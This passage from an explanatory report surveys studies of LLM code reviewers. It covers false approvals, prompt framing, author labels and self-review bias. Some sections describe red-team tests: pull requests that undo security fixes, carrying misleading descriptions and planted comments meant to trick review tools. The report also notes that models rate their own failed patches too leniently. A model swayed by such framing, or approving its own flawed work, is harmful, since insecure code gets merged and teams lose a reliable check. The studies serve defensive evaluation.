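|---|---|---|
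| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers approved the patch in 290 of 495 reviews of wrong patches (59%) and rejected it in 27 of 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). Most rejections of wrong patches named the actual defect, and higher effort led to more rejections of this kind. The extra effort therefore seems to have helped the models find defects, not just reject more often.

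The 59% may overstate the problem. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks, so a reviewer that approved one of them may have read the issue correctly. When Shen and colleagues excluded these 32 patches, they no longer found clear evidence that high effort helped any of the models. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose software has a second model review each change, although a finding that such reviews are unreliable is unlikely to help promote that software.

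A larger study also found that whole patches are difficult to judge. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLM reviewers on 200 issues from Python projects, each with one patch that passed the project's tests and one that failed them. The reviewers saw the issue, the patch, the nearby code and a fairly unreliable warning signal from another model, but they couldn't run anything. A reviewer that approves everything has a false approval rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of zero, which add up to 100%. Random guessing gives the same sum on average. The sum was 70.5% for GPT-5.5, the best of the four, and 96.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, it was less than 29% with the bare question.

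How lenient a reviewer looks also depends on which agent wrote the code. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had LLMs judge patches from 35 public coding-agent submissions and found that they accepted more of the failed patches from more capable agents, after accounting for task difficulty. A later check with eight versions of another agent on the same issues found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false approvals. A likely reason is that a good agent's failures are nearly right. If so, a team that upgrades its coding agent but keeps the same reviewer could see a larger share of its bad patches approved.

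### How the instructions change the verdict

In Jin and Chen's experiment, asking for an explanation mostly made the models harsher, though people often assume it makes a model more careful. The prompts asked for the verdict first, and an LLM writes its answer from beginning to end, so the explanation couldn't inform the verdict unless the model reasoned privately beforehand. The request for an explanation might still have influenced the verdict, because the longest prompt included instructions for what to do after a "no" but not after a "yes", which may have suggested that a fault was expected.

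Mahmud's results fit this account. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a short reason. Mahmud tested asking for the reason first and telling the model to trace the design step by step, both separately and together. Together, the changes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points on the three models that benefited, mostly because those models rejected fewer correct designs. On the same three models, putting the reason first without asking for tracing raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while asking for tracing but keeping the verdict first lowered it by about one point. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

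Asking for reasons can make false rejections more or less common, depending on whether the reasons come before or after the verdict. Mahmud had no version without an explanation, so the two experiments don't overlap completely. Still, a team that requires a verdict at the top of each review may get worse verdicts from some models.

Asking the same model several times is less useful. Mahmud took five answers from each of three models and used the majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. All five answers agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs, so voting could rarely change the verdict.

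Instructions about the consequences of mistakes can fail badly. Kudum and colleagues told the reviewers that approving a bad patch was ten times as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one, and that they should reject any patch with at least about a 9% chance of failing. They scored the decisions with the same ten-to-one weighting, so a reviewer that rejected everything would lose 1 point per issue. All four reviewers lost more, between 1.365 and 3.74 points per issue.

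GPT-5.5 scored worst. Rejecting every good patch would have lost it only 1 point per issue, so it must have approved at least 27% of the bad patches to lose the other 2.74 points. It mostly followed the 9% rule, but applied it to its own poor estimates of the chance of failure. In separate comparisons with the same evidence about the patches, the strict instructions lowered those estimates on average for three of the four reviewers, including GPT-5.5. Lower estimates make approval more likely, while the instructions were meant to make it less likely.

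Kudum and colleagues got better results when they asked the reviewers for the probability, with both kinds of error treated as equally bad, and used ordinary software to apply the strict rule. This removed most of the excess loss, but only because the software rejected nearly everything. The reviewers couldn't identify patches safe enough to approve under such a strict rule, and changing the prompt's wording alone is unlikely to fix that.

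### Why the results differ

Two of these studies tested Claude Haiku 5.5. It approved 3.5% of the buggy hardware designs, but 78% of the wrong Django patches at low effort and 51% at high effort. A fixed tendency to approve can't explain such a large difference between the two studies.

The difficulty of the task probably explains why the three Claude models approved so many wrong Django patches. A hardware design of about 30 lines comes with a full specification, so the reviewer has everything it needs. Django is a large program, the issue may be vague, and the patches had already passed one set of tests, which removes the obvious mistakes. The Claude models rejected 9% of the correct patches, while Haiku rejected 1.8% of the correct hardware designs. They were therefore no more reluctant to object on Django than Haiku was on hardware, and they approved wrong patches mainly because they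 couldn't tell them from correct ones.

A lower threshold would still have caught more of the wrong patches, but it would also have rejected more correct ones. The pooled results for the Django reviews give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.15. If the usual assumptions hold, a reviewer with that sensitivity would have to reject about 38% of correct patches to catch 80% of wrong ones. Some teams might accept that rate for payment code, but few would for everyday changes.

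A tendency to see faults too readily may explain both why models approve wrong feedback and why they reject correct code. In the Singapore study, the judges were approving criticism of code. If the feedback blames a student's correct loop for a fault elsewhere in the program, a model that readily sees faults will agree, which counts as being too agreeable. If the same model reviewed the loop without the feedback, it might reject the loop, which counts as being too harsh. Nobody has tested whether the same models do both on the same programs.

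Only 7.5% of the feedback given to the Singapore judges was invalid, whereas half of Jin and Chen's programs were buggy. The share of bad items affects overall accuracy but doesn't directly change the two error rates. It could change them indirectly if reviewers know the share. When Kudum and colleagues told reviewers that 10% of patches fail instead of 50%, the average estimate of the chance of failure fell by 9 to 24 percentage points, depending on the reviewer. Neither the Singapore judges nor Jin and Chen's reviewers were told the share of bad items.

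Results also depend on whether researchers count verdicts or comments, because the two don't always agree. Jin and Chen found 147 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In 88% of them, the model passed the program while describing a fault in it. GPT-4o gave 61 contradictory answers, and in 93% of them it rejected the program while describing it as correct. Scoring the comments instead of the verdicts would therefore make Gemini look stricter and GPT-4o more lenient. For this reason, the tests of review comments in the previous section can't show how the same models would behave if they decided which code gets merged.

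These experiments don't establish a general approval bias in LLM reviewers. On short programs with clear requirements, most models approved little buggy code and rejected too much good code. On realistic patches, the Claude 5.5 models approved most of the wrong ones, largely because they missed the defects. How readily a model approves code also depends on the prompt, so results from one set-up don't reliably predict results from another, even for the same model.

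The age of the models also matters. Jin and Chen's most dramatic figures, and all of those from Cihan and colleagues, come from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models that are long out of date. The newest judges in the Singapore study date from 2025. Nobody has repeated these experiments on current models. Haiku 5.5's results on hardware suggest that the over-rejection of short, correct programs may be disappearing in at least some models. The false approvals on Django patches are much better evidence of how current reviewers behave, because they date from November 2026.

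## Experiments that change the author or description but not the code

The same reviewer can look strict on one set of code and lenient on another. Experimenters can rule out differences in the code by showing reviewers the same change and varying only the framing, such as the author's name or a statement that the code is safe. If the verdicts then differ consistently, the framing caused the difference.

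### Hiding authors' names at Google

Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues ran a field experiment at Google in early 2019, reported in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*. They built a browser extension that hid the code author's name in the company's review tool and in review emails. Three hundred engineers used it in their ordinary work for about two weeks and reported on 5,217 reviews. A randomly chosen control group of 95 engineers still saw names and filled in similar reports.

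After each approval, the extension asked the reviewer to guess the author. In normal reviews at Google, reviewers named the right person 77% of the time even though the name was hidden, said they were uncertain 21% of the time, and guessed wrong in the remaining 2%. They usually recognised the author from the part of the code or the kind of change. Many had also heard from the author, for example in a message asking for a quick review.

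The exception was "readability" reviews, in which a certified reviewer checks that the code follows Google's recommended practices for a programming language. These reviewers are assigned at random from a queue, so they rarely know the author. They guessed the author correctly only 5% of the time.

Hiding authors' names had no clear effect on speed or quality. Both groups took slightly longer over reviews during the study than before it, and the two groups didn't differ significantly. Engineers were also no more likely to roll back (undo) a change after an anonymous review than after the same reviewers' ordinary reviews in the weeks before and after. A rollback often means a reviewer approved a defective change and somebody noticed. But many defective changes that reviewers approve are never rolled back, and most of these reviewers knew who the author was anyway, so these results are weak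 evidence about the effect of true anonymity.

The experiment did not test whether bias fell, which Murphy-Hill and colleagues thought would require a larger study. Instead, they asked participants about fairness. At the end of the experiment, 31% of the reviewers who had worked without seeing authors' names thought this had made their reviews fairer, but immediately after individual reviews they had said so only 4% of the time. Developers who submitted normal changes felt about as fairly treated in either group.

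The reviewers' comments show more about how an author's name can lead to an approval. Of the 198 who described the main benefit of anonymity, 65 said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on who the author was. One wrote, "I'm more willing to give an LGTM to someone that I 'trust' more" (LGTM, "looks good to me", is Google's approval), and added that this happened even without fully understanding the change. An approval given on trust provides little independent check on the author's work.

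### The same changes under different authors

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, gave real pull requests false authors. Computer science students at the University of Michigan lay in a brain scanner and had 25 seconds to accept or reject each of 60 small changes from open-source projects. The researchers labeled each change with a photograph of a man or a woman, or a picture of a computer, to show its supposed author. About half the students saw a given change with one label, and the rest saw it with a different one.

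The students accepted 84.4% of the changes labelled as a woman's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 78.0% of those labelled as a machine's. They also spent about a second less on the changes labelled as a woman's.

The differences in acceptance are small and uncertain. Taken together they are statistically significant, but the gap between men and machines is less than two percentage points and could easily be chance. The significance test also treated all 1,722 decisions as independent, although they came from only 36 students. Because each change had only two of the three labels, each acceptance rate comes from a different but overlapping set of 40 changes. A few unusually good changes in one set could account for part of the gap.

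Huang and colleagues had no list of defects in these changes, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show whether the students wrongly approved more of the women's code or wrongly rejected more of the men's.

The students' own accounts did not match their decisions very well. Thirty-five of the 37 participants said they had noticed no difference between men's and women's code. They were readier to criticise the supposedly machine-written code, comparing it unfavourably with human code 23 times and favourably 8 times, although human programmers had written all of it. This mismatch is a reason for caution about the Google results on fairness, which also relied on what people noticed about themselves.

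Distrust of machines may also depend on what people are asked. The eye-tracking study *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020) found that people reviewed a patch differently depending on its stated source, but were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool.

Records from Google suggest that an author's identity matters in workplace code review, though they can't isolate its effect. In *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022) found that White, male and younger engineers received less pushback than others. Pushback here means that someone perceives unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. Murphy-Hill and Cheng estimated that the excess pushback took up over 1,000 engineer hours a day at Google.

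These data are observational. Nobody gave reviewers the same change under different names, and engineers in different groups may have worked on different code, in different teams or with different reviewers. Pushback also isn't the same as rejection, since a reviewer may argue unpleasantly and then approve the change. These records therefore don't contradict the slight preference for women's changes among the Michigan students, who had no dealings with the author and wouldn't have to maintain the code.

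### Telling a model that the code is secure

A model can judge hundreds of files several times under different instructions, which would be impractical with people. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gave six LLMs 497 files from open-source projects. Of these, 247 contained a known vulnerability, and 250 were versions in which developers had fixed one. The models judged every file under five instructions: one was neutral, two suggested or asserted that the file was vulnerable, and two suggested or asserted that it was secure.

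The most striking result came from the strongest assurance, that the code did not contain particular types of vulnerability. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% under the neutral instruction to 3.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 95.7% to 88.8%.

The assurance moved GPT-4o-mini from flagging nearly every file to approving nearly every file, but the model could barely tell vulnerable files from patched ones under either instruction. Under the neutral instruction, it flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files, which is not evidence of skill because it also flagged 96.8% of the patched ones. With H at 0.972 and F at 0.968, z(H) is 1.91 and z(F) is 1.85, so d′ is about 0.06 and c is −1.88. After the assurance, H is 0.036 and F is 0.020, which gives a d′ of about 0.25 and a c of +1.93.

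The same calculation for all six models gives these results, with the neutral instruction first and the strong assurance second:

| | Vulnerable files flagged | Patched files flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% → 3.6% | 96.8% → 2.0% | 0.06 → 0.25 | −1.88 → +1.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% → 8.5% | 68.4% → 5.2% | 0.00 → 0.25 | −0.48 → +1.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% → 53.8% | 95.2% → 49.2% | 0.19 → 0.12 | −1.76 → −0.04 |
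| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% → 75.5% | 95.7% → 54.9% | 0.23 → 0.57 | −1.83 → −0.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% → 79.4% | 92.8% → 66.4% | 0.23 → 0.40 | −1.58 → −0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% → 88.8% | 88.0% → 71.2% | 0.54 → 0.66 | −1.45 → −0.89 |

The assurance raised every model's threshold, making the models less willing to object. It did not make them noticeably worse at telling the files apart. Sensitivity (d′) stayed low, and with about 250 files of each kind, changes of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily be chance.

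The assurance slightly improved the models' average accuracy on the two kinds of file. Sonnet's rose from 51% to 60%, because the assurance removed more false alarms than correct detections. A team might still prefer the neutral instruction if missing a vulnerability would be very expensive. But a reviewer that flags 96% of patched files would be almost useless, because developers would soon stop reading its warnings.

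The models' explanations also suggest that most of the lost detections had been raised for the wrong reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked whether the models had identified the actual vulnerability in the files they flagged. Opus had identified it in 54.0% of those files under the neutral instruction and 61.5% after the assurance. Multiplying these figures by the detection rates shows that Opus correctly identified about 52% of all the vulnerabilities under the neutral instruction and 55% after the assurance, and Sonnet 41% and 44%. Both models therefore identified at least as many of the real vulnerabilities after the assurance, even though they flagged fewer vulnerable files.

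GPT-4o-mini was affected more. It still flagged only nine of the 247 vulnerable files, and it gave a correct explanation for eight of them.

The false alarm rates in the table are upper limits, because a patched file can contain other bugs. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flags on patched files and judged that a quarter pointed to a real bug unrelated to the one developers had fixed. For Opus, the share was 57.5%. The d′ values therefore measure how well a model distinguished a vulnerable file from its patched version, which is very hard when the typical file has about 700 lines and the typical patch changes five. They understate how well the models could distinguish a file with a bug from one without.

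Weaker assurance had less effect on most models. Merely suggesting that the code was secure lowered GPT-4o-mini's detection rate to 74.1% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's to 14.6%, but the other four lost less than two percentage points. Telling the models that the code was vulnerable made little difference to most of them, since they were already flagging nearly every file. Haiku, however, flagged fewer files after the weak suggestion of a vulnerability and more after the strong one.

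The assurance was in the reviewer's instructions, which normally come from the team, not the author of the change. (GitHub's Copilot is a partial exception because it reads instruction files from the branch under review.) It is reasonable for a model to rely on its instructions, so this experiment shows what happens when a team tells its own reviewer that the code is safe. An author who writes "this code is secure" in a pull request might not get the same result.

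### Claims in a pull request

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested that separately on two tools that open-source projects use: Claude Code, a general coding agent that projects can set up to review pull requests, and CodeRabbit, a dedicated review service. The researchers took 33 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed and, in private copies of the projects, opened pull requests that undid the fixes. When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 pull requests and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16.

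The experimenters then added simple claims to the descriptions, commit messages and code comments. They claimed that an expert had written the code or that it was correct, or they gave a misleading account of its purpose. In 264 tests of different combinations, only one change went from rejection to approval, and CodeRabbit rejected it in all five repeat reviews.

Sometimes the claims counted against the change. One Claude Code review objected that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments". Claude Code also approved one change under the plain description but rejected it when the description said the change added a protection that the code removed.

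These results are reassuring about plain claims, though perhaps less so than they look. A higher threshold changes the verdict only on changes near the borderline, and most of these were not borderline. When the experimenters reran the plain versions that the tools had rejected, ten times each, Claude Code approved 4% and CodeRabbit 8%. The claims might still have raised the tools' thresholds by an amount that would matter for a subtler bug. Alexopoulos and colleagues also included no sound changes in this part of the study, so they couldn't measure false rejections. (Descriptions that someone deliberately tailors to mislead a particular tool are a much more serious problem.)

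The templates for these claims came from Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, who had found that such claims did influence LLMs. Moon and colleagues used solutions that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests, 200 correct and 200 incorrect in each of five programming languages. They removed all the original comments, added a misleading cue, and asked a model whether the program did what the task required. These are GPT-4o's results on the Python programs, with d′ and c calculated from its error rates:

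| Cue added to the program | Incorrect programs approved | Correct programs rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 15.3% | 1.36 | 0.34 |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 49.0% | 7.8% | 1.44 | 0.70 |
| A comment saying an expert wrote it | 39.2% | 15.4% | 1.29 | 0.37 |
| A comment saying a beginner wrote it | 29.0% | 20.4% | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Variable names replaced with random letters | 44.6% | 12.7% | 1.28 | 0.50 |
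| Comments describing a different task | 17.5% | 39.5% | 1.20 | −0.33 |

Again, the cues mostly changed the model's threshold for approval. The words "correct code" made GPT-4o approve nearly half of the incorrect programs and reject about half as many correct ones as before. Claimed expertise had very little effect, while claimed inexperience had more and made the model stricter towards both correct and incorrect programs.

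The effect of random variable names is harder to explain. GPT-4o approved more programs that had them, although they make code much less readable and a reviewer who cared about maintainability would object to them. Moon and colleagues found that even two-letter replacement names made approval more likely, and that longer names had a larger effect. Perhaps the names made the code harder for GPT-4o to follow and it defaulted to approval, though that is a guess.

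The comments describing a different task had the largest effect, but some of that effect may be defensible. A comment that contradicts the code is a maintainability defect, and a reviewer should mention it. But the models were asked whether the program met the stated requirement, and a wrong comment doesn't change the answer.

Asking the models to write test cases before judging a program did not remove these effects. But the models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old. The tools in the later experiment used newer models and could consult the rest of the repository, and the changes they reviewed removed security protections instead of just producing a wrong answer. Any of these differences could explain why claims that influenced Moon and colleagues' models had almost no effect on the tools.

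### Authors' reputations and earlier verdicts

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* tests author labels more directly, along with two other kinds of framing. The researchers gave eight LLMs code in three programming languages and asked whether it was vulnerable. In one comparison, the prompt attributed the same code either to a principal security engineer who had worked on Project Zero, Google's team for finding vulnerabilities, or to a newly hired junior developer. In another, the prompt worded the task either reassuringly, such as by asking the model to check that the code meets security standards, or alarmingly, such as by asking it to identify threats. In the third, the prompt included an earlier verdict that the code was safe or vulnerable.

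The experimenters scored susceptibility by how much the detection and false alarm rates differed between the reassuring and alarming versions. Average susceptibility was 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. All eight models were susceptible, but not always in the expected direction. Some flagged the junior developer's code less often, or flagged code more often after an earlier verdict of "safe". A company that wanted to correct for this bias would therefore have to test its own model first.

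Detection rates and false alarm rates moved by nearly equal amounts, while precision hardly changed. When a cue changed a model's verdict from "safe" to "vulnerable", the model often failed to identify the actual vulnerability. An alarming cue would therefore be a poor way to improve a reviewer, since it produces more warnings without much more understanding. However, the prompts limited explanations to ten words, which may have made it harder for models to reason about the code or show that they understood it.

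The effects were 1.3 to 2 times as large for vulnerabilities that require an understanding of what the code means as for those with a recognisable pattern. This fits the rejections by the deployed tools. The code author's reputation matters little when a change plainly removes a security check, but a reviewer with only a vague suspicion may rely on that reputation. For example, a reviewer of the checkout change might trust a senior engineer to have handled expired discounts elsewhere.

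It is sometimes reasonable for a reviewer to be influenced by an earlier verdict. If a good scanner has just found a vulnerability in a file, a reviewer should look harder at that file. But a reviewer who doesn't know how accurate the scanner is can't know how much weight to give its verdict. This influence also makes two automated checks less independent than they appear when one receives the other's conclusion.

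### Women's and men's code

In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026), LLM reviewers approved 70.6% of women's submissions and 62.9% of men's. Unlike the reviewers in the Michigan experiment, they never learned the author's gender, because the prompt contained only the code. The men and women had written different code, with the help of an LLM of their choice, so any preference must have come from something in the programs.

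Janzen and colleagues describe the gap as a bias because measures of correctness and quality were similar for the two groups. About 38% of the women's submissions and 43% of the men's passed their tests. But the prompt also covered readability and maintainability, which automated measures capture only crudely. The reviewers may have detected a real difference that the measures missed.

The gap could also be due to chance. There were only 97 submissions, 39 by women and 58 by men, and 11 models reviewed each one. The test that made the overall gap look significant treated these as 1,067 independent reviews. If several women happened to write programs that models review favorably, each program would count 11 times. When Janzen and colleagues looked at each provider separately, only the Llama models, hosted by the company Groq, showed a significant gap (52.6% compared with 36.2%). For Anthropic's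 models, the gap was 2.7 percentage points.

A more worrying result, unrelated to gender, is that the models approved about two thirds of all submissions, although only 40 of the 97 passed their tests. Even if the models approved every working program, they must also have approved at least 42% of those that failed. The prompt didn't include the task, so the models couldn't check the code against its stated requirements. For example, a password checker that allows spaces looks correct to a reviewer who doesn't know that spaces are forbidden.

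### How far people and models can be compared

These experiments don't show whether people or models are more easily swayed, because they used different cues and measured different things. The students in the Michigan experiment saw a photograph, and the models in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* read an explicit statement about professional standing. The gap of about five percentage points between women and men in the first therefore can't be compared directly with the 18.4% average for author labels in the second. A fair comparison would give people and models the same code changes, some defective and some sound, with the same labels.

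It is also unclear whether framing affects people's thresholds in the same way. The experiments on models included both sound code and vulnerable or incorrect code, so they can separate sensitivity from threshold. Huang and colleagues used code with no known defects, and when Braz and colleagues warned human reviewers of a vulnerability, every change contained one, so neither study can separate the two. The Google reviewer's account of approving trusted colleagues' work more readily suggests something like a higher threshold, but it doesn't measure one.

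Anonymity should be much easier to achieve for LLM reviewers than for human ones. A reviewer at Google may have worked with the author for years and could recognise their work without a name on it. An LLM in a fresh session usually gets the author's identity only from a line of text, which software can remove.

### Hiding the author or the description

Hiding authors' names from human reviewers appears easy but of limited use. Murphy-Hill (2022) explains in *Using research to make code review more equitable* that Google later offered it in its review tool, which replaced authors' names with anonymous animals. It works best where reviewers don't already know the author, as in the readability reviews. Reviewers who know the code well tend to give the most useful comments, but they are also the most likely to guess who wrote it.

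Almost half of the 233 reviewers who described the main drawback of anonymity mentioned missing context, such as the background to a change or how urgent it was. About a fifth said anonymity made it harder to talk to the author. Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommended showing the author's time zone, revealing the name after approval, and letting reviewers reveal it earlier if necessary. Reviewers revealed the name early in fewer than 1% of reviews, sometimes with good reason. In one case, an engineer had added themselves to the list of people responsible for some code, and the reviewer needed to know who it was before approving the change, but the extension had hidden the new name.

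An LLM reviewer needs the author's name less than a human reviewer does, because it doesn't have to arrange a conversation. Except for changes to permissions, a name or job title is also weak evidence of whether a particular piece of code works, so removing names from the model's input would probably lose little useful information. Removing them would be better than telling the model to ignore them, since prompts of that kind did not protect models from misleading context in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*.

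Hiding the description withholds more useful information from the reviewer. Alexopoulos and colleagues removed it from the pull requests that Claude Code and CodeRabbit had approved with tailored descriptions. Claude Code then rejected 12 of 17, and CodeRabbit rejected 4 of 15. When the commit messages and code comments were removed as well, the only remaining approvals were ones the tools had also given with the plain description. Hiding text can therefore undo its influence. But all of these changes were bad, so the test doesn't measure how many good changes the tools would wrongly reject without an explanation.

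The number could be large, because the diff shows what the code does but not what it should do. If the online shop decided to let customers keep expired discounts until midnight, a reviewer who couldn't read the description might report the change as a bug. Zheng and colleagues found that models already miss some defects because they don't understand what the code should do. Hiding the description would make those defects harder to find.

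A false description can also help a reviewer catch a bad change. Claude Code approved one of the restored vulnerabilities under the plain description but rejected it after noticing that a false description contradicted the code.

Removing comments from the code has a similar drawback, because reviewers should check comments too. A reviewer who never sees a comment can't object if it is wrong or out of date, and future developers will have to rely on it.

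A team could instead tell the reviewer the purpose of a change but leave out the author's assurances. The reviewer needs to know that a change is supposed to speed up the checkout page, but not that the author has "thoroughly tested" it or considers it safe. The purpose could come from the original request for the change, especially if someone else wrote it. Alternatively, the model could list possible defects from the code alone, then read the description to decide which of them matter. It might still drop a correct objection because the description is persuasive, but a person could read the original list. None of these studies tested either approach.

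A team's instructions to its reviewer need as much care as the author's text, because they produced the largest effects in both studies of vulnerability detection. Neutral wording doesn't solve the problem, since five of the six models flagged at least 88% of the patched files under the neutral instruction. A team would have to test each version of its wording on past changes, both defective and sound, and count the false approvals and false rejections.

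## Experiments on models reviewing their own or each other's code

Removing the author's name doesn't make a model's review of its own code independent, because the model may miss the same defects when reviewing as it did when writing. A second model helps only to the extent that it misses different defects.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 40% of defects. If their misses are independent, both will miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they tend to miss the same defects, more will get past both. For two reviewers with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses, the share that both miss is

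p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the reviewers miss exactly the same defects. Suppose each reviewer misses 40 of 100 defects. The second reviewer would catch 24 of the 40 that the first missed if their misses were independent, but only 12 if the correlation were 0.5, leaving 28 that both miss.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common, because some defects are harder to find than others. If each reviewer misses 10% of the easy half of the defects and 70% of the hard half, each misses 40% overall. If their misses are independent within each half, both reviewers will miss the same 25% of defects, which is a correlation of about 0.38. Correlated misses therefore don't prove that two reviewers have the same flaw.

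### Programs and models that fail together

John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that programs written separately by human programmers can fail together more often than independence would predict. They were testing N-version programming, which relies on separately written versions of a program being unlikely to share a fault. Their programmers all worked from one specification, for an example defence system called the Launch Interceptor Program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such failures to programmers reading ambiguous specifications in the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning alike. A reviewer who works from the same vague request as the author could go wrong for the same reasons.

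Extra versions can still be useful when their failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and reports that groups of programs were more reliable on average than single ones.

The largest measurement of shared errors across LLMs uses multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, versus 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

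Choosing models from different companies would have avoided little of this agreement. On the first leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy, pairs from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than pairs from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, so errors may become more alike as models improve.

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. A team needs to know how often two reviewers are both wrong about the same change, so these figures can't go into the formula for two code reviewers. If the only answers are "approve" and "reject", two reviewers who are both wrong always give the same answer.

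### Preference for familiar code

A model might review its own code too leniently because it prefers code in that style, because it is continuing the conversation in which it wrote the code, or because it repeats its misunderstanding of the task. These explanations call for different remedies. For example, starting a new session would remove the earlier conversation, but the model would keep its preferences and might misunderstand the task in the same way.

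In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested whether models prefer their own style. They showed a model two short Python programs for the same task, one of which it had written, and asked which was better without saying who wrote them. Other models judged the same pairs, because a model that chooses its own program may have written the better one.

Barkhordar and Thapa tested four pairs of models and found a clear self-preference in only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Haiku's program 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek chose it 64.2% of the time. The gap between Haiku and DeepSeek remained when the researchers looked only at cases where both programs passed their tests or both failed, so it wasn't due to Haiku being better at recognizing working code.

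The preference disappeared when software removed comments, built-in documentation and type labels, and gave local variables generic names. Haiku then chose its own program 47.8% of the time, and Gemini chose Haiku's 48.9% of the time. Haiku mostly seems to have preferred documented code, whoever wrote it. When it compared a Gemini program with a DeepSeek program and only one was documented, it chose the documented one 76% of the time.

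The models were also poor at recognising their own work. Barkhordar and Thapa showed five models one program at a time and asked each model whether it had written the program. Balanced accuracy ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5 never answered yes, while Gemini and Grok 4 Fast answered yes for most programs, including other models' work.

So these models show little general preference for their own code, but the evidence is limited. The programs averaged between 7 and 20 lines, and GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five. Choosing the better of two programs also differs from deciding whether one is good enough to merge.

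### Reviewing code in the conversation that produced it

Developers often ask a coding agent to check its work in the same conversation where it wrote the code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that this makes models more lenient. They had models write patches for real GitHub issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct, either in a new conversation, in a later turn of the original one, or in the same response as the patch itself.

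When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, it would rate a patch that passed its tests higher than one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it gave the rating in a later turn of the conversation where it wrote the patch, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one response.

The self-ratings rose mainly for the patches that failed. Most of the cues in the previous section changed a reviewer's threshold without much affecting sensitivity, but here sensitivity fell too. If the usual bell-curve assumptions hold, the drop from 99% to 89% means that sensitivity (d′) fell from about 3.3 to 1.7.

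When Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 patches written by GPT-5 but formatted as Sonnet's own earlier output, Sonnet still separated good patches from bad about 99% of the time. The large effect on correctness ratings appeared when the model had written the patch itself, so the layout of the conversation doesn't fully explain the result. A company that tests its self-review setup only on code the model didn't write could miss the problem.

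In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that tricked models into writing insecure patches. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. But simply telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference. Each model's average risk rating usually varied by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, depending on who it was told had written the patch. Giving Sonnet more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

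Starting a new session is an easy remedy, but it won't make a reviewer good at finding difficult defects. The Claude 5.5 models reviewed the Django patches in new sessions and still approved more than half of the incorrect ones.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* found much less benefit from reviewing in a new session. Those reviews had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original conversation, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, only the reviewer in the original conversation could see the initial request, which may have helped it. Only a third of the material was code, and the rest was tutorials and presentation scripts.

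The records behind that comparison are also weak. In one run of same-conversation reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results files. Song Tae-Eun, who conducted the study, excluded that run but could not verify the remaining same-model records. Khullar and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this question because it had models rate the same patches in different settings.

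### Repeating the author's misunderstanding

Starting a new session doesn't prevent a model from repeating the assumption that led to a bug. If a model wrote the checkout change, it might have assumed that the expiry code would clear every stored copy of a discount. The new session would contain no record of that assumption, but the model could make it again when reviewing the diff.

Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Models less accurate than the first scored too high, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the first model had made the same mistake. In many cases, the inflation was greater for models from the same company as the first.

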